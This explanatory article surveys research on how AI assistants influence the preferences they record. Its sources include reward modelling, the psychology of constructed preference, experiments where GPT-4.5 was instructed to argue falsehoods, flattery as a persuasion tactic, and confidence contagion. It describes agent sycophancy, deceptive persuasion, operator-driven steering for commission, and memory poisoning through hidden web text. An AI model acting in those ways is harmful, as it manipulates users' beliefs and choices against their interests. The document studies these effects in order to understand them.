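# How Trust in Conversational AI Agents Shapes the Preferences They Record

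## How an assistant learns what a user wants, and how it can influence the answer

Conversational AI agents, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, talk with users in ordinary language and may also act for them, for example by buying a book or booking a room. Many shops and travel companies run their own agents. An agent learns much of what a user wants from the conversation, through what the user asks for, which suggestions they accept and what score they give afterwards. But the agent's answers and recommendations are part of the same conversation, and a user who trusts the agent may adopt them. If the agent then treats the user's reply as a preference, it may partly be recording its own influence, and it may act on that record for months.

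Several fields have studied parts of this problem. Psychologists have long examined how people form preferences when asked for them. Researchers in human–computer interaction measure trust in automated advice, and machine-learning engineers build the methods that turn human feedback into training data. Some of the terms these fields use sound interchangeable in everyday speech but have different meanings.

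### Trust, reliance and influence

Trust is an attitude, the user's expectation that the agent is competent and on their side, and researchers usually measure it by asking people. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the agent's output, for instance by booking the hotel it suggested. Trust makes reliance more likely, but Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that the relationship is not linear, since people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) notes that a person may even have to rely on a system without trusting it much. A booking is therefore weak evidence of trust, and a user who reports high trust on a questionnaire may still not follow the agent's next piece of advice.

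Overreliance means following the agent when it is wrong, or more often than its accuracy warrants. For example, a programmer overrelies on the agent by accepting code with a security hole they know enough to spot. This definition works well when someone can check the answer, but less well for matters of taste or life choices, which have no agreed standard of correctness. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that overreliance in these areas is harder to detect and possibly more consequential. Most preferences are of this kind. When a traveller accepts a suggested hotel, an observer cannot tell from that alone whether she deferred too much, because there is no agreed standard for which hotel is right for her.

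An agent can influence a user by persuasion or by framing. Persuasion means trying to change what a person believes or wants by offering reasons, evidence or appeals, such as the argument that a central hotel will save an hour of travel each day. Framing is how a speaker describes, orders or selects the options, as distinct from the facts about them. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) describes the standard demonstration by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, in which people look more favourably on a medical treatment when they read its survival rate than when they read its mortality rate, although the probabilities are identical. Framing is harder to notice than persuasion because a list that happens to begin with central hotels contains no claim for the user to check, unlike the argument about travel time.

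The agent's tone can also influence the user's answer. Language models often phrase things assertively whether or not they are right, and users can mistake polish for reliability. Sycophancy, the tendency of an AI system to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, can influence the answer even though the agent appears to follow the user. If a traveller wonders aloud whether the centre might be fun, and the agent replies that this is an excellent idea and that the centre is clearly the place for her, the agent has helped turn a passing thought into a preference.

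### Four kinds of preference record

A preference record is anything the agent or its developer keeps as evidence of what a user wants. Four kinds matter here, and they differ in who uses them and how far their effects reach.

| Record | What it consists of | Who uses it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | A click, a booking, a purchase | The agent, or the platform behind it | Often at once, to rank the next options |
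| Rating | A score, a thumbs-up, a survey answer | The developer, the company that deploys the agent, or researchers | After the exchange, to compare answers or versions |
| Memory entry | A stored note about one user | The assistant | In later conversations with that user |
| Training label | A judgement that one response is better than another, or good enough | The developer | In the next round of training, with effects on every user |

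One act can produce several records. A thumbs-up is a rating when a product team counts it, and it becomes a training label if the developer trains on it. Some systems learn directly from users' choices. Recommender systems that learn by reinforcement (trial and reward) generally treat engagement, such as a click, as the reward for that moment (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024, *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*). The click reflects the person's state of mind at that moment, including any effect the system has already had on it.

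Training labels can come from sources other than ordinary users. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists human annotators, expert raters, other AI systems and automatic checks of whether a task succeeded, and states that the source determines which distinctions a model can learn. A wrong memory entry affects one person, who may be able to find and delete it, but a skewed set of labels alters the behaviour of a model used by millions of people, none of whom can see the labels.

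### From comparisons to a reward model

Developers usually show a rater two responses to the same request and ask which is better, rather than asking for an absolute score for each. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) described an influential version of this method, in which a person compares short segments of an agent's behaviour and the system infers a goal from the comparisons. When applied to language models, the technique is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

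The comparisons train a reward model, a model that scores outputs and whose scores then guide the training of another model. To get from comparisons to scores, engineers need a rule that connects the two. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B as

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

where r_A and r_B are the scores of the two responses. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1 and the probability is 1/(1 + 0.37), or about 73%. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same 73%, since only the difference counts. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%.

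Training applies this rule in reverse, starting from raters' choices and finding scores that fit them. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how engineers alter a language model to produce a single score for a request and a response together. For each comparison, they compute a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. If the model scores A 1 point higher than B, the penalty is 0.31 when the rater picks A and 1.31 when the rater picks B. The training procedure adjusts the model's internal weights to reduce the average penalty over many thousands of comparisons. The finished reward model can then score responses that no human has seen.

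These methods assume that people already have preferences and that their choices reveal them. The Bradley–Terry model supposes that every item has a "latent strength", which the observed choices reflect with some noise, and the 2017 paper speaks of preferences that a reward function generates. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) calls this kind of assumption idealised, since it credits each person with well-defined and consistent preferences. Engineers know that the formula simplifies, and they use it because it often works. Some of its failures are purely logical. For example, no set of scores can fit a person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) adds that if raters differ in their tastes, comparisons of pairs alone cannot recover how those tastes are distributed, and that researchers would need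 rankings of three or more responses. A deeper difficulty is that a person may not have had the preference before being asked.

### Preferences that form when someone asks

A constructed preference is one that a person forms while answering a question, so the way the question is asked can influence it. In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), the psychologist Paul Slovic reviewed more than two decades of experiments on the subject, many of which he ran with Sarah Lichtenstein. In one study, they offered two bets to people at the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas. The safer bet gave 11 chances in 12 of winning 12 chips and 1 chance in 12 of losing 24. The long shot gave 2 chances in 12 of winning 79 chips and 10 chances in 12 of losing 5. Both are worth 9 chips on average. Each participant chose one of the bets and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each of them.

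People chose the safer bet and the long shot about equally often, but they priced the long shot higher about 88% of the time. Even among those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% priced the long shot higher. Slovic's explanation is that asking for a price draws attention to the amounts of money, because a price is itself an amount of money, while asking for a choice draws attention to the odds. A related study replaced the cash with prizes such as cinema passes and restaurant dinners, and the share of reversals fell from 41% to 24%, as that explanation predicts.

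The result threatened economic theory, and the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit it. They listed thirteen possible objections, including that people behave oddly around psychologists, and designed experiments to address them. The reversals persisted. A later study by Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman found that only 10% of the reversals involved circular preferences and that the other 90% came from the change in how the question was asked. So if one agent asked a user which of two items she wants and another asked what she would pay for each, the two could store opposite preferences even if both recorded her answers correctly.

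Results from casino bets may not carry over equally to all ordinary requests. Economists eventually eliminated the reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. People choosing between familiar breakfast cereals have had plenty of repetition and feedback, but people choosing a hotel in a city they have never visited have had little, and they will not find out what the other hotel would have been like. Slovic applies the constructive view to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes and surgical treatments. The review article *Values and preferences* notes that if "constructed" only means that a preference changes with context, then every preference is constructed. For an agent's records, it is more useful to ask the narrower question of whether the user would have answered differently had the agent behaved differently.

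Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) apply this psychology to training labels in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They accept that the standard assumption is reasonable when raters share an understanding of what they are judging, hold stable views on it, and face a question that does not distort those views. Many comparisons between a clearly good and a clearly bad answer probably meet these conditions, but judgements about political neutrality or emotional support often do not. Some raters may have no view and answer to be cooperative. The political scientist Philip Converse found this pattern in opinion surveys in 1964, when the same people gave nearly unrelated answers to the same question at different times.

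Defenders of current practice reply that a rater who picks A in three contexts out of four has a weak preference, which the Bradley–Terry model can represent. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that this is often the right reading, but they object that it lumps together people who are weighing real considerations, people who have no view, and people who are reacting to wording or order. In the earlier example, 73 raters in 100 pick response A, which gives a fitted difference in scores of about 1. If none of the 100 had a view beforehand and A won because it sounded more certain, the fitted difference would still be about 1, because the formula has no term for how the choice came about.

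Correcting for such effects is also difficult. A developer who wants to remove the influence of wording needs some idea of the underlying "true" preference, but *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* raises the possibility that no such preference exists. It also raises the concern that somebody could use "corrections" to remove inconvenient feedback.

### The preference loop

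The preference loop is the cycle in which an agent influences a user, records the response as a preference and acts on the record. For example, a woman with a budget but no opinion about districts asks her assistant for a hotel in Lisbon for three nights. The assistant finds forty hotels that fit and recommends one in the centre as clearly the best choice for a short stay. She has no reason to doubt this and says yes. The assistant books the room and stores the note "prefers central hotels". Some months later, she asks for a hotel in Vienna. The assistant reads its note, drops the hotels outside the centre and offers a central one, remarking that she likes to stay in the middle of things. She agrees again, and two bookings now support the note.

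The note may be an example of agent-shaped feedback, which is a choice, rating or statement that would have been different without the agent's earlier influence. This can be true even though nobody lied to her and she may have enjoyed both trips. If she would have agreed just as readily to a quiet hotel by the river had the assistant suggested it first, the note describes the assistant's opening suggestion. If she would have turned the river hotel down and asked for something central, the note is accurate, however much she trusts the assistant. The booking history is the same in both cases, so researchers need comparison groups who receive different suggestions, or none. The second booking adds little evidence because the first note removed the alternatives that could have contradicted it.

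The assistant also wrote a general rule in its note, although she had accepted only one hotel, at one price, for one trip. That generalization would be doubtful even if the assistant had not influenced her answer.

The agent, its operator or an outside party can influence the preference that gets recorded. The agent may have picked up habits in training, possibly without anyone intending it, such as an emphasis on city centres from travel writing on the web or a confident tone that training rewarded. The operator, meaning the company that deploys the agent, may earn a higher commission on central hotels and instruct the agent to list them first. An outside party, such as a hotel chain, may hide text in a web page so that the assistant stores a note in the chain's favour. Security researchers call this memory poisoning, and it can bypass the user's answer altogether. All three may leave the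 same sentence in the agent's memory of the traveller, but the remedies differ. A developer can retrain a model, a regulator can require an operator to disclose commissions, and an attack by an outsider calls for technical defences.

Some influence from an agent is acceptable. Kanwal and Tran argue that asking people what they want is already an intervention, so even an agent that only asks questions shapes the answers. They also point to institutions that deliberately shape preferences with good reason, such as schools that teach fairness and health services that discourage smoking. The closest parallel to an assistant is a doctor. Slovic reports the philosopher Douglas MacLean's argument about informed consent. MacLean argues that if patients form their preferences while the doctor explains the options, the doctor cannot simply supply facts. The doctor is helping to form those preferences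 and should do so knowingly, without dominating the patient. MacLean offers no simple rule for this, advising only that the conversation must be more involved than usual.

The traveller to Lisbon is in a similar position. Suppose the assistant tells her that the central hotel is noisy at night, that the river hotel is cheaper and twenty minutes away by tram, and that people on short visits often pay extra to avoid the tram. If she then picks the centre, the assistant has influenced her, and she is better able to choose than before she asked. The assistant would then have some basis for noting that she prefers central hotels on short trips, after hearing about the noise and the price. After the original exchange, the assistant could accurately record only that she accepted a central hotel on its recommendation and gave no view of her own.

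## Trust in an adviser that is always wrong

The traveller who accepted a central hotel in Lisbon had no reason to doubt her assistant. If bad advice made users doubt their assistants, the preference loop would partly correct itself, because a poor adviser would soon lose its influence over what users say they want. Whether this happens depends on how well people can judge an adviser from experience, which psychologists were studying long before chatbots existed.

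Their usual method is the judge–adviser experiment, which *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* traces to the psychologists Sniezek and Buckley. One person, the judge, answers a question, receives advice and then answers again. When the answers are numbers, researchers calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (second answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

If a judge guesses that a town has 10,000 inhabitants, hears 20,000 from the adviser and changes the guess to 13,000, the weight on the advice is 0.3. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* reports that the average weight in such experiments is typically also 0.3, so people mostly stick with their own view. *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* attributes this to judges' confidence in their first answer combined with low trust in the advice.

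Most of these experiments used human advisers who gave only a number or a choice. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, adapted the design to open conversation with language models. They ran four experiments and preregistered their hypotheses and analysis plans, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards.

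### Five conversations with an adviser

Participants first answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, each with two possible answers, and rated their confidence in each from 0 to 100%. In one question, a sourdough starter doubles in size every day and fills its jar on day 10, and participants had to choose whether the jar was half full on day 5 or day 9 (the correct answer). The questions were hard enough that participants got about half right, no better than guessing.

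Each participant then discussed five of the questions with "an advisor" in a chat window, for up to five minutes each, and answered each one again. In the first three experiments the adviser was GPT-4.5, an OpenAI language model. Jones and colleagues told it which answer to argue for and allowed it to lie.

The first four conversations gave the adviser a track record. They covered questions the participant felt very sure about, two of which the participant had answered correctly and two incorrectly. Depending on the participant's group, the adviser argued for the correct answer in all four conversations, in two or in none. In every group, it agreed with the participant twice and disagreed twice, so participants could not judge its quality by how often it agreed with them.

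In the fifth conversation, which was the test, the adviser always argued against the participant's first answer, and Jones and colleagues counted how often the participant switched. In Experiments 1 and 2, about half the participants first answered this last question incorrectly, so even an adviser that had been wrong in all four earlier conversations was right about half the time.

### What a track record is worth when users can check

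The 123 psychology students in Experiment 1 saw the correct answer after every conversation, so by the fifth they knew how often the adviser had been right. An adviser that had always been right changed the participant's answer in 95% of cases, compared with 80% for one that had been right half the time and 61% for one that had always been wrong.

Some participants would have switched without any persuasion, because they had been close to guessing. Jones and colleagues estimated the chance of this as

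chance of switching = (1 − c) / 2

where c is the participant's confidence in the first answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone who is certain never switches by chance, and someone with no idea switches half the time. For the final question, the experimenters had deliberately picked one on which the participant felt unsure, to make any effect of persuasion as large as possible. Average confidence was 21%, which gives a baseline of about 40%. The baseline is a calculation and not a measurement, since no group answered the questions twice without an adviser.

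The adviser with four errors therefore did significantly better than chance, by about 21 points. It also moved participants' confidence 19 points towards its answer, though this fell just short of statistical significance. Both figures are high considering what the participants had seen. When a question has two possible answers, an adviser that is right half the time is no more useful than a coin toss, but one that is always wrong is very useful if the judge does the opposite of what it recommends. Participants who realised this would have switched less often than chance.

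Participants had noticed the always-wrong adviser's errors. When asked how likely they would be to follow its recommendations in a real situation, they rated it 2.5 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.1 for the always-right adviser. Yet they followed its advice in 61% of final conversations. Trust (the attitude) had fallen much further than reliance (the behaviour). The final conversations also did not make participants more accurate. Across the three groups, 51% of answers to the last question were right before the conversation and 47% were right afterwards.

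### When nobody reveals the answer

Experiment 2 repeated the procedure with 128 students but never showed them the correct answers. The adviser's record now made no difference. The adviser changed the participant's answer in 90% of cases after four correct recommendations, 88% after a mixed record and 89% after four wrong ones.

These results left room for doubt because Jones and colleagues had run the two experiments at different times, and because an adviser that already succeeds 90% of the time has little to gain from a good record. Experiment 3 addressed both problems by randomly assigning 420 students to receive feedback or not, and by making the final test much harder. The last question was now the one that the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. The chance baseline fell to about 3%. About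 half the participants had no conversation and saw only a one-line hint stating which answer was correct. The table shows how often participants gave up a correct answer for a false one.

| Adviser's record | Conversation, with feedback | Conversation, no feedback | Hint, with feedback | Hint, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% | 25% | 19% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% | 6% | 16% |

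With feedback, participants in conversation followed the good adviser about three times as often as the bad one. Without feedback, participants followed the bad adviser, which had been wrong four times, slightly more often than the good one, though chance could easily produce a gap of that size. A good record may still have a small benefit, because only 97 people had conversations without feedback, and a rough calculation from the published figures can't rule out an advantage of up to ten points.

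Earlier judge–adviser studies had found that people could sometimes tell how good an adviser was without being told the correct answers. In one study, participants guessed the dates of historical events. An adviser who dated the American constitution to 1450 would be obviously wrong to anyone with a rough idea of the period. Jones and colleagues suggest that a choice between two answers gives fewer such clues, and that a language model's fluent explanation or confident tone can hide a weak answer.

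Jones and colleagues conclude that people start out relying heavily on language models and need to see errors before they rely on them less. The high success rates in first conversations support this, but the table fits it only partly. Feedback cut the bad adviser's success from 48% to 21%, but it was also associated with higher success for the good adviser (67%, against 38% without feedback). Seeing an adviser proved right therefore seems to build reliance too. Experiment 4 weakly supports this. The planned comparison found no significant gain from a good record, but Jones and colleagues judged it poorly designed. In a fairer comparison they added afterwards, an AI adviser's success rose from 74% to 90%.

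### Hints, human advisers and the value of an argument

In Experiment 3, conversation changed 42% of answers overall, and hints alone changed 17%. With feedback, participants learned to ignore bad hints, even though a hint has no personality or argument to judge. They may simply have learned from the adviser's record how well its recommendations predicted the right answer. On the main measure, conversation did not significantly increase this learning. On changes in confidence, a good record had about twice as much effect in conversation as with hints, but that result was only just significant.

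In Experiment 4, some of the advisers were people and the rest were GPT-5. The judges were 263 American adults, recruited online and older on average than the students, and all received feedback. Across all five conversations, including those where the adviser agreed from the start, judges ended up with the adviser's answer 83% of the time when it was an AI and 65% when it was a person. In the final conversation, AI advisers with a perfect record changed 90% of answers, compared with 55% for those with a mixed record. For human advisers the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that chance could easily explain.

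The experiment compared a fluent AI with strangers typing quickly, not with human experts. The human advisers were other participants, who had to argue for an answer picked at random and often knew no more about the subject than the judge. Their typical message was 56 characters long, against 237 for the AI. An adviser who is correct but cannot explain why may get little credit for it. A traveller's real alternative to an AI might be a travel agent or a friend who knows Lisbon.

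### False claims, flattery and deceit

Users have some protection if true claims are easier to defend than false ones. Jones and colleagues pooled the conversations in which the adviser's record gave no clue to whether its current claim was true. In these conversations, AI advisers changed the participant's answer 81% of the time when arguing for the truth and 71% when arguing for a falsehood. Most of the gap came from participants who felt sure of their first answer. The truth's estimated advantage was about 1 percentage point for a participant who was 50% confident and about 17 points for one who was 90% confident. But confidence doesn't protect users reliably, because 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

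This advantage appeared only with argument. With bare hints, participants were no better at resisting false answers than true ones. In conversation, some false positions failed under questioning, and others failed without it. When GPT-4.5 had to argue that the sourdough jar was half full on day 5, it conceded in 54% of conversations.

Participants appeared able to reject a false claim without becoming more wary of the adviser that made it. In the first four conversations of Experiment 2, the always-right adviser won 83% of its disagreements and the always-wrong adviser won 53%, even though nobody revealed the answers. In the fifth conversation, on a question participants knew less about, the two advisers were equally persuasive.

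Jones and colleagues also examined which tactics were associated with success. They used a language model to label 3,563 conversations, after comparing its labels with those of human raters on a sample. Flattery, such as praising the participant's logic, had the strongest association. An AI adviser that flattered the participant in its first message had about 2.5 times the odds of success, which is the difference between a 70% success rate and one of roughly 85%. The analysis accounted for how the participant had opened the conversation, but this is a correlation, and the adviser may have flattered people who already seemed likely to agree. GPT-5 flattered participants in 8% of comparable conversations, against 40% for GPT-4.5, and was still very persuasive, so an adviser can evidently persuade people without flattery.

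Participants were poor at working out why an adviser had been wrong. When asked after Experiment 1 about the always-wrong adviser, they rated honest error almost as likely as instructions to mislead them (averages of 5.7 and 5.9 out of 7). The model could have answered the questions correctly but was following instructions to mislead. The consent form had warned participants that the study involved some deception, a warning that few users of a shopping or travel assistant receive. A traveller whose assistant keeps suggesting expensive hotels because the operator earns commission may assume it is making mistakes and ask it to try again.

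### Too little trust and too much

Research on older kinds of computer advice often found the opposite problem. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) named people's tendency to choose a human forecaster over a more accurate algorithm. In the first study, 361 people at a university laboratory acted as admissions officers and predicted how well business students had done. Some first saw a statistical model's forecasts for 15 students beside the true results. Others saw how their own forecasts had turned out, or saw both or neither. They then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus. The model was more accurate than the human forecasters in all five studies, but people who had watched it perform were less willing to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human. Dietvorst and colleagues explain that people lose confidence in an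 algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, found the reverse. Lay people followed advice more closely when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person, on tasks such as predicting the popularity of songs. The effect weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professional forecasters relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, which made them less accurate. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020), which summarises a talk on these experiments, adds that the professionals, who worked in national security, heavily discounted any advice they received.

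The two results are compatible because they arise under different conditions. Aversion is more likely once people have seen an algorithm fail, or when they have expertise or an estimate of their own. *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors* (2021) describes an experiment in which participants were at first about equally likely to adopt investment advice from a human expert (56%) and from an algorithm (57.7%). By the seventh day, the algorithm led by about 16 points. Then its model visibly failed, and adoption of both kinds of advice returned to roughly where it had started.

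The task matters too. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis, combines the results of more than 160 studies. Its co-author Jackson Lu, quoted in MIT's *How we really judge AI*, says people prefer AI when they consider it more capable than humans and see no need for personal treatment. If either condition isn't met, they prefer a human. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from two decades of experiments and found a small average aversion to AI, but they say consumers' resistance is changing rapidly and is partly a product of how researchers study it.

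The puzzles that Jones and colleagues used meet both of Lu's conditions fairly well, which may help explain why reliance started high. Feedback on errors then reduced it, much as in the study by Dietvorst and colleagues. Reliance fell most with bare hints, which resemble the output of a statistical model. The always-wrong adviser succeeded only 6% of the time with these hints, compared with 21% in conversation. A conversational adviser can argue its case again on every question, whereas participants in the admissions study had to commit to one forecaster for ten rounds. People can thus put too little trust in a good model that makes occasional errors and too much in a bad one that gives good explanations.

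### Preferences have no answer key

The finding that a track record matters little without feedback comes entirely from students at one American university, since everyone in Experiment 4 received feedback. Both models are also becoming outdated. OpenAI has retired GPT-4.5, and GPT-5 came out in August 2025. Both had instructions to persuade, whereas most errors by everyday assistants are presumably accidental. Participants earned nothing for correct answers, and five short conversations in one sitting are a weak substitute for months of use. Jones and colleagues measured answers right after each conversation, so nobody knows how long the changes lasted. The changes were also much larger than those in big persuasion trials on political questions, partly because the adviser always disagreed on the final question.

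Every question in these experiments had a right answer, and Jones and colleagues say it is unclear how far the results extend to politics or ethics, where people hold strong views tied to their identity. Preferences about hotels, books or careers are even less like the questions tested. Some evidence suggests that people would be harder to sway on these preferences. Confident participants resisted persuasion better in all four experiments, and someone who cannot sleep through traffic noise can be confident that she wants a quiet room. Lu's second condition suggests that people will be warier of AI when the task calls for personal treatment. An assistant that remembers a user's past trips may overcome that wariness, but neither the meta-analysis nor the four experiments tested this.

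The outlook is worse for preferences that are still forming. People often ask for advice because they have no firm view, and participants without a firm view were the easiest to persuade, whether the claim was true or false. People forming a preference also lack the correction that worked in Experiment 1, where a participant who accepted day 5 for the sourdough jar saw a minute later that the answer was day 9. The traveller to Lisbon may discover that her room is noisy, but she never tries the hotel by the river. If she enjoys the trip, she will probably credit the assistant with good advice, even if the other hotel would have suited her better. When the assistant later tells her what she likes, she may take this as independent confirmation.

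## How the agent's confidence becomes the user's own

When an assistant tells a traveller that she likes to stay somewhere central, she may adopt either the claim or the degree of certainty it conveys. Jones and colleagues mainly counted how often people changed their answers. But a person can also become surer of the same answer, and an agent that stores only the answer does not record that change.

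### What the model computes and what the user reads

An agent's accuracy is the share of its answers that are right. Its internal confidence is the probability the model assigns to its answer, and its expressed confidence is how confident its wording sounds to a reader. A speaker is well calibrated if the claims they make with 80% confidence turn out right about 80% of the time. Language models compute a probability for each possible next word, so researchers can measure how strongly a model favours answer A over answer B. On multiple-choice questions, these probabilities track accuracy fairly well, but users normally see only the prose.

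*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much information about an answer's reliability is lost between a language model and its reader. The 301 participants, all American adults, saw questions from school subjects, professional exams and trivia quizzes, along with a model's answer and explanation, and judged how likely each answer was to be right. Their score was the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 50%. The models' internal probabilities scored 75 to 78% on the same measure, while participants who read the models' ordinary explanations scored 59 to 60%.

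On the multiple-choice questions, participants also thought the models were more accurate than they were. The choice of questions may partly explain this. Steyvers and colleagues wanted an even spread of the models' internal confidence, so they included many questions that were hard for the models, which got only 50 to 63% right. People used to better answers from chatbots would expect higher accuracy. The choice of questions does not explain why participants had such trouble telling good answers from bad ones.

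### Hedges and long explanations

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues instructed the models to say that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", whether or not their answers were right. Participants' confidence rose with each step for all three models. The models also gave reasons that matched the confidence they were told to express. For example, GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, had correctly answered that two carts that collide and stick together have the same velocity. When told to sound unsure, it wrote that the carts might be moving in different directions.

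Participants were also more confident in an answer when its explanation was longer, but they became no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. A third version gave only the answer and the expression of certainty, in about nine words. The long explanations were longer because the instructions set no limit, not because the models had more knowledge.

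Other tests of hedging had similar results. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it opened with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 88% with "I'm sure it's". All the figures are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so small differences mean little. Still, the neutral opening "I would answer it's" reached 68%, which suggests that people hear a fair amount of confidence in a statement that claims none. *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, tested hedging in a search engine built on a language model. First-person expressions of uncertainty lowered both users' trust and their agreement with the answers, according to *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), by Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang.

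Hedging could therefore help if it followed the model's internal confidence. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's probability. In those ratings, participants judged the models' accuracy more closely and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But no participant used an assistant that hedged reliably. The method also needs a probability to report, and it is not obvious how to get one for the claim that a particular traveller would enjoy the centre of Lisbon, as one can for a trivia answer.

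### Confidence that outlasts the AI

These studies all concern what people think of the agent's answer. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked whether an AI's confidence also changes what people think of their own judgement. Psychologists had already found that when two people make decisions together, their confidence converges, and that some of the convergence remains when each later decides alone. Either person can adjust to the other, but the AI in this experiment did not adjust, so any convergence had to come from the user.

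The 270 participants, all American adults, guessed whether people in a census dataset earned more than $50,000 a year. For each person, they saw eight facts, such as age, education and occupation. They answered 120 questions in three rounds of 40 and moved a slider to show both their guess and how sure they were, from 51% to 100%. In the first and third rounds they worked alone. In the second, an AI model gave its own guess and its confidence as a percentage. The model was right 80% of the time and its confidence averaged 80.4%, so it was well calibrated.

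Even in the second round, participants gave their own guess and confidence before they saw the AI's. They had seen the AI's confidence only on earlier questions, so if their self-confidence changed, they were not just agreeing with the number on the screen. For each round, Li and colleagues calculated the gap between a participant's average confidence and the AI's 80.4%.

The gap shrank by 0.42 standard deviations in the second round, a small to medium effect. In the third round, without the AI, it was still 0.30 standard deviations smaller than at the start. The effect was weaker for the half of participants who learned after every question whether they had been right. Their gap shrank by 0.32 standard deviations, then widened until it no longer differed significantly from its starting size. Without feedback, the gap shrank by 0.53 standard deviations and was still 0.41 smaller in the third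 round. Feedback had also weakened the influence of the always-wrong adviser.

Li and colleagues also varied the AI's role. Some participants made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer, some had the computer adopt whichever answer came with more confidence, and others only watched the AI decide. The AI's role made no detectable difference, so people may pick up an AI's level of confidence just by watching it.

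Participants were right 64% of the time on average without the AI's help, and this did not change significantly from round to round. As most participants' confidence moved towards the AI's, it therefore moved further from their accuracy. In the second round, 201 of the 270 were overconfident but less confident than the AI. Someone in this group who is right 64% of the time and 72% sure is overconfident by 8 points, and if working with the AI makes her 78% sure, that rises to 14. The effect helped the 25 people who were overconfident and more confident than the AI, because it lowered their confidence.

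Among participants who had the final say, those with badly calibrated confidence were less likely to accept the AI's corrections when it was right, and also less likely to follow it when it was wrong. Li and colleagues think these participants had become surer of themselves and so relied more on their own answers. A user can pick up an agent's confidence and then use it to resist the agent. If the traveller does this with a preference the assistant gave her, she will defend it as her own, and an observer looking for deference will not see it.

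The AI had a more direct influence on participants' final answers, which they gave after seeing its answers. Their average confidence was within 3 points of the AI's, compared with 8 points for their first answers. The gap was smaller when they agreed with the AI, as one would expect if people who accept an answer also adopt the AI's confidence in it.

The study's design leaves some doubt about whether the AI caused the change in confidence. Every participant saw an AI in the second round, and its average confidence was always about 80%. Most participants began below that level, so if practice made people more confident, the result would look much like movement towards the AI. Li and colleagues point out that some people who began above 80% became less confident. This is evidence against a general rise, although people with unusually high averages in one round tend to land nearer the middle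 in the next anyway. A better test would randomly assign some participants to an AI that averaged 60% and others to one that averaged 90%. The AI also displayed a number and did not converse. The third round came straight after the second, in a session of about half an hour, and it is not known whether the effect lasts until the next day.

### How a sycophantic agent makes a rational user surer

An agent can raise a user's confidence through the examples it chooses, even if it expresses no confidence itself. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) describes sycophancy as a sampling problem. A sycophantic agent responds to the user's guess with examples that would be typical if the guess were correct. The user doesn't know the examples were chosen this way and treats them as ordinary evidence.

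As a simplified example, suppose a hotel is either good, in which case 80% of its reviews are favourable, or poor, in which case 20% are. A traveller who has seen one photograph thinks both equally likely, but to start the conversation she tells her assistant that the hotel looks good. An unbiased assistant would ignore the remark and show her a random review. If the hotel is poor, the review will probably be unfavourable, in which case she should lower her estimate of the chance that the hotel is good from 50% to 20%. With enough random reviews, she will learn whether it is good or poor.

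The sycophantic assistant picks a review as though the first traveller had guessed correctly, so the review has an 80% chance of being favourable, whatever the hotel is like. A favourable review raises her belief that the hotel is good to 80% and an unfavourable one lowers it to 20%, so it averages 68%. A second traveller sees the same photograph but guesses that the hotel is poor. The assistant chooses reviews to fit that guess, and her belief that the hotel is good averages 32%. The two travellers' average is still 50%, as it was at the start. On average, each is now surer of her own guess, but together they have learned nothing about the hotel. If the first traveller reads ten reviews in the expected proportion, eight favourable and two unfavourable, she will put the odds that the hotel is good at 4,096 to 1.

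Batista and Griffiths prove the general result. Let d₀ be what the user already knows, h any hypothesis, h* the hypothesis she states, and d₁ the example she gets back. They assume that users state hypotheses in proportion to how strongly they believe them. The user's new belief in h, averaged over everything she might say and every example she might get, is

average new belief = Σ over d₁ of [ p(d₁|h) p(h|d₀) / Σ over h′ of p(d₁|h′) p(h′|d₀) ] × [ Σ over h* of p(d₁|h*) p(h*|d₀) ]

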